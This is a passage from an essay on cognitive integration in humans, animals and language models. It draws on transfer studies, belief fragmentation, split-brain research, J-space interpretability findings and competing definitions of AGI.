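Members of an active comparison group also do something demanding, so they have similar reasons to expect to improve. An effect of 0.30 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 62nd percentile. Even near transfer, which is improvement on tasks similar to the trained ones, may come from learning tricks that suit memory tests rather than from a better memory.

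The figure is exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero where no correction showed a clear benefit. But far transfer was only 0.04 in studies with active comparison groups before any correction, so a different choice would have changed little. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a later review, reaches the same conclusion about general mental training for athletes.

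Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from tests given immediately after training. Schooling lasts much longer than such training, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year raises IQ by one to five points. But school teaches many skills at once, so this gain needn't come from one skill improving the others. Reading, for example, is useful for both law and cookery because both use text, even if learning to read doesn't improve any other mental ability.

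People also fail to transfer ideas they have just learned. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could use a ray to destroy a tumour, given that a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, which about 10% of people think of unaided. Some participants first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 30% of them solved the puzzle, and about 75% did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many participants therefore had the idea they needed but didn't think to use it without the hint.

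### Cards and under-age drinkers

Peter Wason's selection task suggests that even simple logic can be tied to particular subjects. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and only about one in ten gets the right answer.

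In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking that everyone drinking beer was old enough. Four cards showed "drinking beer", "drinking Coke", "22 years old" and "16 years old". According to Nautilus, 75% solved this version by choosing the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None solved an abstract version.

According to the teaching site InThinking, Griggs and Cox thought that people solve familiar versions by remembering relevant experiences. This would explain why British participants had found an earlier puzzle about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes easy. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that Griggs and Cox couldn't repeat the result with Americans, who presumably had no memories of such a rule.

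But people can do well with unfamiliar rules. In 1989 Leda Cosmides told students about an imaginary tribe in which any man who eats cassava root, a prized food, must have a tattooed face. About 75% chose the right cards when the rule was a law about who had earned the food, but only 21% did when a similarly unfamiliar rule described people's habits. Cosmides concluded that humans have an evolved module for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

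She also reversed the law, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logic then requires turning over the cards for the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. Most people still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, so they were looking for cheats rather than applying logic.

Critics think a more general ability could explain these results. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permissions. When they stated a rule in the form "to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P", with no story about sharing or cheating, 61% of people solved the problem, compared with 19% for a rule about cards. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, although nobody gains by breaking them.

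Cosmides and her colleagues replied that the mind has a separate module for reasoning about precautions. They tested R.M., a man with extensive brain damage, who solved 70% of problems about precautions but only 39% of those about social exchange. People without brain damage solved about 70% of both. A single scheme for reasoning about permissions can't easily explain this difference, but the evidence comes from one patient with damage in several parts of his brain.

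Fodor believed in modules for perception but rejected this one. He argued that the two versions of Wason's task are different problems. In the version with letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the version with beer, they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. If he is right, the difference in how well people do is weaker evidence for isolated skills than it seems.

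### Beliefs that never meet

The philosopher David Lewis once held three beliefs about Princeton that couldn't all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He argued in 1982 that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about Nassau Street was in one fragment, the belief about the railway in another, and the belief that they were parallel in both.

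Lewis's explanation avoids a problem in logic. Any claim follows from a contradiction, so if he had believed everything that followed from all his beliefs together, he would have believed every claim. He did not, because each fragment was consistent and he drew conclusions from only one at a time.

Fragmentation needn't involve contradictions. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo compare human memory with a phone book, which makes it easy to find Mary Smith's number but very hard to find out whose number ends in 4071, even though it contains both answers. They also ask readers for an English word that ends in "mt". Most readers know "dreamt" and could spell it immediately, but many can't think of it when given only the ending.

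Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by listing what information it can use for each purpose. Their *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a theory of decisions in which a person has several sets of degrees of confidence and acts on a different set for each kind of choice. Each set has to respect obvious logic, but the person doesn't have to see every consequence of their beliefs.

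The idea that beliefs are fragmented explains some failures better than others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds it promising but calls it "a crude simplification". He gives the example of a chess player who doesn't realise that a move will lead to checkmate. The player can see the whole position, so the failure may happen because working out the consequences takes too long. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, also favours fragmentation but says that we still need to determine how to construct these models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational.

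An experiment gives some evidence that people keep old beliefs alongside new ones. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The students were slower and less accurate on statements where science contradicts a childhood intuition, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun", than on those where the two agree, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth". They had known the science for years, but the older belief still seemed to interfere. It could interfere only if both beliefs were active at once, so the students' beliefs were less completely divided than Lewis's.

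### What brings the parts together

Some parts of the brain, which the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, take part in almost every difficult task. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people during tasks that included arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distracting information. The same small areas of the frontal and parietal lobes were more active in the harder version of each task. The researchers looked for this overlap within each person, because averaging scans from several people can make neighbouring areas look like one.

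Even so, the smallest area a scanner can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and different tasks might use different neurons within it. Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. In a 2010 study of 80 patients by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues, damage to this network predicted a loss of general problem-solving ability, while the same amount of damage elsewhere did not. If many tasks do need the same small network, that might also explain why people have to make two decisions one after the other.

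Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, suggests how specialised parts of the mind could share information. The parts work at the same time, mostly without our awareness, and compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once. Information that enters the workspace becomes conscious and available to all the other parts. For example, someone who becomes aware of a smell of smoke can describe it, remember the oven and run downstairs.

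In 2001 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people words for 29 milliseconds. Words hidden from awareness by other shapes activated mainly visual areas of the brain. When people could see the words, activity was stronger and spread to the parietal and frontal lobes. This fits global workspace theory, but a 2025 study of 256 people found little sign of the second burst of activity that the theory's supporters had expected to follow a picture's disappearance. The theory could still be right about how information spreads through the brain even if it is wrong about what makes us conscious.

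Language may also combine information that would otherwise stay separate. Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested this in 1999 in a rectangular room with one blue wall. Adults saw an object hidden in a corner, turned round with their eyes closed until they were disoriented, and then looked for it. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, and the blue wall shows which is right. Adults normally used both clues, but while repeating recorded speech they searched the two corners about equally often, as young children had done in a similar room. Clapping a rhythm didn't have this effect.

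Later studies weakened the conclusion. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found in 2008 that adults could use the blue wall while repeating speech if they were given clearer instructions or tested in a larger room. Fish and monkeys can also combine such clues, and some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. Language probably makes it easier to combine some kinds of information, but the brain can also combine information in other ways.

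### When surgeons cut the main connection

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) write in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* that a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right can report seeing only "dog" but draw a fire with the left hand. Each half of the brain has understood its own word, but the patient never reports the two combined as "hot dog".

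Results like this led many textbooks to say that these patients have two minds. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) questioned this in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, after testing two patients extensively. Neither patient could tell whether a picture on the left matched one on the right, so their vision was still divided. But both could report when something appeared anywhere in view, and could recognise its position and identity far more often than by chance. They did so equally well whether they answered in speech or with either hand, even on trials where they felt confident.

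Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the two halves may be signalling to each other. One half might move the eyes or tighten a facial muscle, and the other could learn to use the movement as a clue. In the joint review *Split-Brain*, researchers on both sides (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) add that lower parts of the brain still connect the halves and that each half has some control over the arm on its own side. They agree that the evidence can't yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. The answer matters for global workspace theory, which seems to imply that two halves that communicate so little should become two conscious agents.

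The patients also keep some kinds of visual integration and lose others. Most can't compare shapes on the two sides, but they can tell whether two sloping lines would meet if extended across the middle. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports that one patient had stopped combining the two sides automatically without noticing, but could still combine them deliberately.

A very small connection may be enough to prevent all of this. Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a man who still had about one centimetre of it at the back. He showed no disconnection on any of their tests. They had expected him to have trouble naming objects he held in his left hand, because the back part usually carries visual information. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and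 colleagues analysed brain scans and found that activity in the two halves of the brain also remained coordinated with only this much of the corpus callosum left.

He had almost six years to recover before the first tests, while the others had between six months and three years. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues' patients still couldn't compare the two sides decades after surgery. His brain may have learned to send new kinds of information through the remaining fibres. If so, integration depends on what the parts learn to exchange as well as on how many fibres connect them.

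### How integrated humans are on each test

| Test | Where humans are integrated | Where they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What we see can inform almost any belief | Knowing the truth doesn't remove some illusions |
| Capacity | We can combine items from quite different domains | We can hold only about four at once, and decisions often have to wait |
| Transfer | Skills spread to similar tasks, and a hint can make an old idea useful | Training one skill rarely improves unrelated ones |
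| Belief | We can compare any two beliefs once we think of both | Beliefs can conflict for years if nothing brings them to mind together |

Averaging these results into one score would hide that the limits they show have different remedies. A notebook helps with limited capacity, and a hint or a map can help someone connect ideas they already have, but none of these makes the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. One result can also change without the others in the same person, as when S.F. learned to remember ten times as many digits but no more letters than before.

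## What a more integrated mind could do and what integration costs

We can imagine a mind that holds forty items in working memory, where humans hold about four, and that becomes a better cook by learning chess. Nobody has built or met such a mind, so we can describe it only by starting from a known human limit and asking what would change if that limit were removed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished "quality superintelligence", a mind at least as fast as a human's and vastly better at thinking, from minds that only work faster than ours or that consist of many minds working together. Part of his case rests on people with narrow deficits. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise a familiar tune, though the rest of her mind works normally. If one person can lack a talent that most people have, all of us may lack talents that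 some other mind could have, even with no more computing power than a brain, though the argument doesn't identify any.

### Proposals for new senses and better connections

One of Yudkowsky's suggestions in 2002 was a sense for computer code. Humans write programs with visual and auditory machinery that evolved for other purposes, such as escaping from tigers, and he thinks this is one reason we are so bad at programming.

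Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares this sense with colour vision. A blue cup reflects different light at noon and by candlelight, but we see at once that it is blue. A "codic cortex" would similarly recognise what two programs have in common. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. One program might find a number by calling itself to get the previous two, while another starts at the beginning and keeps adding. A human programmer has to work out that they give the same answers, but a mind with a codic cortex would see it immediately. Even this sense would sometimes fail, because no method can tell for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

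Yudkowsky also suggests combining deliberate and automatic thought. A chess master often sees good moves at a glance but has to calculate their consequences slowly and consciously. He imagines Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs whose results would become part of his intuitive view of the board.

A third suggestion is better introspection. We can remember a birthday party, but we can't observe how the brain stores the memory or how practice strengthens a skill. A mind that could observe such processes in itself might find out why it kept making a mistake and correct the cause.

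Sotala adds that digital minds might copy skills from one another. If one learned surgery, it could pass the skill to the rest without years of training. But the skills that are easiest to copy are self-contained, and so poorly integrated with the rest of the mind. A good surgeon also uses her general knowledge of people, for instance to notice that a colleague is worried, so copying only her hand movements would leave out much of her skill. Sotala accepts that copying works only to the extent that skills come in separate modules. He also accepts that most of the advantages he lists depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and nobody knows whether they will be.

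A more integrated mind would still need specialised parts. Sotala argues that a specialised module does better than a general method because it exploits regularities in its own kind of problem, while a general method has too many possibilities to consider. A codic cortex would be one such module, and it would make the mind more integrated only if other parts could use its results.

### A notice about glue

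Anna, an engineer, reads in a supplier's notice that a glue her company uses softens at 60 °C, not at the 80 °C listed on its data sheet. Suppose another mind has exactly the same knowledge and skills as Anna, but each of its skills can use every other.

Both minds know that the glue is in a drone Anna is designing now and in a car dashboard bracket she designed three years ago. They know that a dashboard can reach 70 °C in the summer sun, and they have read some complaints about rattling dashboards, all from hot places. They also know that people who repair phones have trouble opening them.

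| | Anna | The integrated mind |
|---|---|---|
| What it updates | Her belief about the glue and her plans for the drone | The same, and its beliefs about every earlier design that used the glue |
| What it notices | That the drone's motor may get too hot for the glue | Also that the bracket may come loose in hot weather, which would explain the rattling |
| What it can do next | Choose another glue for the drone | Also warn the car maker, and propose the glue for phones, so that repairers can open them with gentle heat |

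Anna already knows everything she needs for the last column. If a colleague asked where else she had used the glue, she would probably think of the bracket and start to worry. The notice doesn't mention cars, so it doesn't remind her of the bracket. The idea about phones is harder to come up with, because she has to stop thinking of softening as a fault.

A good database of parts would have found the bracket, and other engineers might have thought of the phones. Sotala argues that companies and universities can do more at once by adding members, but that they can't design new mental modules and become less efficient as they grow. He is responding to the view that these organizations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Yudkowsky observes that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. He thinks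 we use groups to solve hard problems only because we can't use one big human instead. The comparison gives his view some support, but humans differ from chimpanzees in much more than how well the parts of their minds are connected.

An error in the notice would also mislead the integrated mind more. A misprint would lead Anna to change one design, but the integrated mind would revise its beliefs about many designs, and perhaps about why the cars rattle. To reverse those revisions, it would need a record of which conclusions depended on the notice. Fodor saw a similar benefit to limiting integration in encapsulated perception, since an animal whose hopes affected what it saw might overlook a predator.

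### Would that mind call humans general?

We can get some idea of how such a mind might judge us from how people have judged Neanderthals. In 1996 the archaeologist Steven Mithen argued that Neanderthals knew a lot about animals and were skilled at making stone tools, but that their minds kept the knowledge and the skill largely separate. This would explain why they seemed not to make tools from bone, since they would have thought of bone as part of an animal rather than as material. On his account, modern humans can combine the two kinds of knowledge.

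In 2013 Marie Soressi and colleagues described bone tools that Neanderthals made about 50,000 years ago, apparently for working hides. The find weakened Mithen's example. A more integrated mind could underestimate us in the same way if it judged us by the few things we left behind.

If the integrated mind knew us well, its judgment of how general we are would depend on why we fail. We consider chimpanzees less general than ourselves because there are many things they can't learn, however patiently someone teaches them. Anna understands the problem with the bracket after one question, which no series of hints would get a chimpanzee to do. If all our failures were like hers, the integrated mind should conclude that we are slower and less reliable but about as general as it is. It would have reason to see us as we see chimpanzees only if it could also learn many things that we couldn't grasp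 with any amount of help. The best candidates are ideas that require considering far more than four things at once.

### The octopus and its arms

Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part III* points out that vertebrates, from fish to humans, inherited one basic plan for the nervous system from a common ancestor. The octopus, a mollusc, has a very different plan. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms.

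An octopus's arms can do a lot without its brain. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. It extended in nearly the same way as an intact octopus's arm. The brain can therefore leave the details of the movement to the arm.

An octopus's brain also seems unable to use some of what its arms detect. In the 1960s Martin Wells found that octopuses could learn to tell rough objects from smooth ones by touch. He couldn't teach them to tell heavy objects from light ones, even though an arm adjusts its pull to the weight it is holding. A person who picks up two shopping bags adjusts her grip to each one and can also say which is heavier.

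But the arms don't work entirely alone. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze that only one arm could enter. The arm had to leave the water on its way to the food, so it couldn't find the way by taste. Most learned to guide the arm by sight to the right compartment. In 2020 the same group reported that octopuses could also learn to choose the correct side of a maze by feel, so at least some information from the arm must reach the brain.

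An octopus combines some information less well than we do, and its nervous system is arguably less integrated than ours. But this arrangement needs fewer long connections and lets the octopus search several crevices at once, which suits an animal with eight flexible arms well.

### What the parts of a language model share

A language model has no arms or eyes to keep separate, and most models aren't designed with separate modules. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks inside Anthropic's Claude models for something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe humans have.

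A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers worked out which patterns in these numbers make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. To find patterns that work in many situations, they averaged the effects over a thousand texts. They call this set of patterns the "J-space". It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and about 25 of its patterns are active at a time.

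They then tested whether the model uses these patterns to reason. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "8". The pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

If many parts of the model use the same pattern, replacing it once should change the answers to many questions. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap failed most often with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the method doesn't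 find the right patterns for them.

Some processes don't use the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. One part of the model was using the correct language, but this didn't correct what the model reported. People who see the Müller-Lyer illusion have roughly the opposite problem, since they can report that the lines are equal but still see them as unequal. The comparison is limited because the researchers caused the model's conflict by interfering with it.

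The model can also bring information into the J-space when a task requires it. To break lines in the right place, it has to track how many characters it has written, but this count normally stays outside the J-space. When asked for the count, the model brought it into the J-space. Changing the count there altered the model's answer but not where it broke lines.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, think that many of the 25 active patterns are aspects of the same idea, and that the model holds about six coherent ideas at once, compared with three or four in human working memory. Holding an idea in mind made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic, so it too has limits, though perhaps not the same ones as ours. Brain activity can loop back and sustain itself, but information in the model moves only forward through the layers, and the model can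 return to an idea only by producing more text.

Neither group is a neutral judge, because Gurnee and colleagues were studying their own company's models, and Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the search. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the whole structure the theory describes. Their method finds only ideas that the model can express in a single word or part of a word.

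One of their examples gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of new senses. When the model processed a protein's raw sequence, patterns for the protein's biological function became active. People usually can't tell what a protein does by looking at the letters of its sequence. The example suggests that a mind can learn to recognise things in a domain where humans have to rely on instruments and calculation, though it doesn't show that the model perceives proteins as we perceive colours.

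### Knowledge that models fail to carry across

A language model may also fail to use what it has learned in a slightly different context. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models were often much better at reversing a fact when it was in the prompt than when they had learned it in training.

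Models also have trouble combining facts they learned separately. Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance at combining the two unless they wrote out the steps. They did much better when both facts appeared in the same text. Newer models may have fewer of these problems, but the tests show that a model can be good at combining ideas within one text and still be poor at combining what it learned separately.

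A model's account of its own work can be wrong too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for their own actions.

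### Checking every belief against every other

A fully integrated mind would notice whenever its beliefs contradicted one another. It could check them with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Suppose Tom believes that it is Sunday, that the shop is shut on Sundays, and that the shop is open. The table needs four lines, because "it is Sunday" and "the shop is open" can each be true or false. No line makes all three beliefs true, so his beliefs contradict one another.

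Every additional independent belief doubles the number of lines. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Even in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it couldn't finish checking 138 independent beliefs.

| Independent beliefs | Lines in the table | Time on the ideal computer |
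|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Far less than a billionth of a second |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 82 days |
| 120 | About 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 236,000 years |
| 138 | About 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 62 billion years |

The last figure is more than four times the current estimate of the universe's age, and an ordinary person has far more than 138 beliefs.

A truth table is the crudest way to check them, however. Modern programs can often check many thousands of claims by ruling out whole blocks of lines at once. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Beliefs about "all" or "some" things are even harder to check, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can both find every contradiction among them and recognise every set that has none. No computer can therefore be fully integrated in this sense, but a mind could still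 find many more of its contradictions than we do.

Cherniak (1983) had already criticised philosophers for assuming that an agent has an ideal memory and treating forgetfulness as a problem only for teachers and engineers. In one of his examples, a man who knows that flames ignite petrol doesn't think of this in time and holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Cherniak argued that people have to search their memories selectively, because they could never act if they first had to go through everything they knew, and that some failures like this are therefore unavoidable.

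### Wiring, interference and delay

Connections also take up space and use energy. Linking every pair of the brain's 86 billion neurons would require about 3.7 × 10²¹ connections, 37 million times as many as in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses.

In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested whether a penalty on connections could cause modules to evolve. They simulated the evolution of small networks that received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. When selection favored fewer connections as well as accuracy, the networks became much more modular than when it favored accuracy alone, and often had a separate part for each side. They also adapted faster when the task changed. Dividing a mind into parts may therefore make it better at learning, at least when its tasks also divide into parts, as this one did.

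A mind can save wiring by sending information through a shared hub. Linking every pair of 1,000 parts directly would take 499,500 connections, while linking each part to a hub would take 1,000. But the parts then have to take turns using the hub, which may help explain why our workspace holds so little.

When skills share machinery, learning one can also erase another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly forgot the first, because both depended on the same connections. Mixing old sums with the new ones prevents much of this forgetting, but a mind with many skills would have to spend a lot of time practising old skills. Giving each skill its own connections also prevents it, but then learning one skill can't improve another.

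Signals also take time to travel. In the brain's slowest fibres they move at about a metre a second, so crossing 15 centimetres takes 150 milliseconds. Thicker fibres are much faster, but the brain has room for fewer of them. Machines can send signals far more quickly, yet a message through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. In that time, a processor that runs a billion steps a second could run 100 million. The parts of a planet-sized mind would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately.

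Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which shows how much a shared step can slow a mind down. If *f* is the share of the work that different processors can do at the same time, then *n* processors do the whole job faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 10% of the work has to go through one shared step, a thousand processors are only 9.9 times as fast as one. Sotala adds that extra processors might still help the mind consider more things at once, as a larger working memory would.

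### Would other minds face the same limits?

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that aliens will think in ways similar to ours, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He expects them to have symbols for objects, causes, goals and the like, since these let them solve new problems with fewer resources. He also thinks that some ideas, such as arithmetic, are so much simpler than their alternatives that any evolving mind will come across them. As evidence, he describes examining a few thousand of the simplest Turing machines with his student Daniel Bobrow. Most stopped or got stuck in loops, and all those that did anything interesting were counting.

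Minsky's arguments, which he himself calls "very weak", give some reason to expect aliens to know about numbers. Alien minds probably also have separate parts, since wiring and signal delay limit any mind. But minds with the same kinds of limit need not be equally integrated. Octopuses and humans have very different nervous systems, even though they evolved on the same planet under the same physical laws.

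Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, goes further and claims that no naturally evolved mind can be more intelligent than ours. He thinks that once a species has language and culture, natural selection stops making it smarter, so intelligent aliens should have stopped at about our level. But culture doesn't always end natural selection. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among some human populations after they began keeping cattle. Even if Miles were right about evolution, his argument wouldn't apply to a designed mind.

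A mind might be more integrated than a human's despite these drawbacks. Cherniak's calculation doesn't rule out a working memory of eight items, which would allow 28 pairs instead of the six we get from four. A designer could also give a machine more energy and more room for wiring than a human head allows.

Such a mind would still have to choose what to compare. Suppose the integrated mind in the glue example has 10,000 beliefs and can check a million combinations a second. It could compare every pair in 50 seconds, but comparing every group of three would take 46 hours, and every group of four about 13 years. When it reads the notice, it has to think of the rattling cars without first going through everything else it knows.

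## What this means for defining AGI

Most definitions of AGI compare a system with people, so a mind could be more general than ours and still not qualify. To see which definitions have this problem, we can apply them to three minds:

- Ruth is an ordinary person. She finished school, drives a bus, and has forgotten most of the mathematics she once knew.
- The weak generalist is a machine that can learn every kind of task people can and many kinds they can't, such as telling at a glance what a protein does from its sequence. But it learns slowly, and at human tasks it never gets better than a typical ten-year-old.
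- The alien can hold forty items in mind and use any of its skills in any task. It has learned our languages and sciences, along with several sciences that no human can follow. But it can't tell human faces apart or read their expressions.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of studies of how test scores rise and fall together. Each ability makes up 10% of the total score, and an AI counts as AGI only if it scores 100%.

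| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has several parts. To test memory storage, for example, a user might ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel she showed it the day before. OpenAI has released several more capable models since GPT-5, so the 57% score doesn't describe current systems.

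Ruth would not score 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the aims of the Congress of Vienna and the value of an integral. If she got nothing for calculus and half marks for algebra, probability, science and history, but full marks for everything else, she would score 94%. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence.

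The standard is a well-educated adult, which Ruth may not be, but few well-educated adults would get every mark either. The test covers abilities that are each common among educated people, but someone can easily lack a few of them. If there were fifty unrelated abilities and 95% of educated adults had each one, only about 8% would have all fifty. A deaf adult could lose up to 12 points, ten for hearing and two for remembering sounds.

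The alien would lose points when asked to identify a facial expression or recall the name of someone it met yesterday. If it lost three points on these questions, it would score 97% and fail, and it would get no credit for the sciences that only it understands.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a different comparison with people, based on ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

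Testers would give a system and a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of these adults the system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues give no scores for real systems, and they say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Google DeepMind competition to build the missing tests.

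Burnell and colleagues don't say exactly which results would count as AGI, but they do say that a system below the human median in even one of their ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people would have them too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be.

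The alien's result would depend on who designed the tests. A faculty's score combines many tasks, so the alien could make up for doing poorly with faces by doing well on other perception tasks. But it might score below the median in social cognition if most of the tests of that faculty used photographs of people.

Burnell and colleagues expect to add abilities that humans lack. Some machines already perceive distance with laser pulses, for example, and language models take in text directly instead of seeing it on a page. For now, the researchers treat taking in text directly as an easier version of reading, and require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

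### Most tasks and most jobs

Other definitions require success at most tasks instead of all of them. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, whose framework separates narrow systems from general ones, also grade performance in five levels:

1. Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
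4. Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues place a general system at a given level if it performs at that level on most mental tasks. According to *AGI Defined*, an article about their framework, they rated the large models of the time as "emerging AGI".

Ruth would get the same rating. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so she would be compared with accountants at accounting and with translators at translation. The alien could be superhuman despite its trouble with faces, and Morris and colleagues allow systems at this level to have abilities that no human has.

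OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ruth and the weak generalist would not qualify, but the alien probably would, since most paid work doesn't depend on recognising faces. But the value of work can change when machines learn to do it. If a machine made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping would be a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the machine's skill at it would count for less toward meeting the definition.

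### The argument that AGI is already here

In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. No individual human can do everything humans can do, so we can't require this of a machine. We call individual people generally intelligent because they are competent in many domains, and Chen and colleagues say current models meet the same standard. They don't think a general intelligence has to be perfect or resemble a human.

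All three of our minds should pass this test. The alien's blind spot wouldn't matter, just as Ruth's poor calculus doesn't. The weak generalist should pass too, because we consider ten-year-old children generally intelligent.

The argument works well against any definition that Ruth would fail. It is less convincing about what a mind can learn. Ruth can't do accounts, but if she took an office job she could learn to do them over several months and still remember how a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories, so a model could match everything Ruth does today without matching her ability to learn a job. Newer systems can keep notes between sessions, which narrows this difference if the notes count as part of the system.

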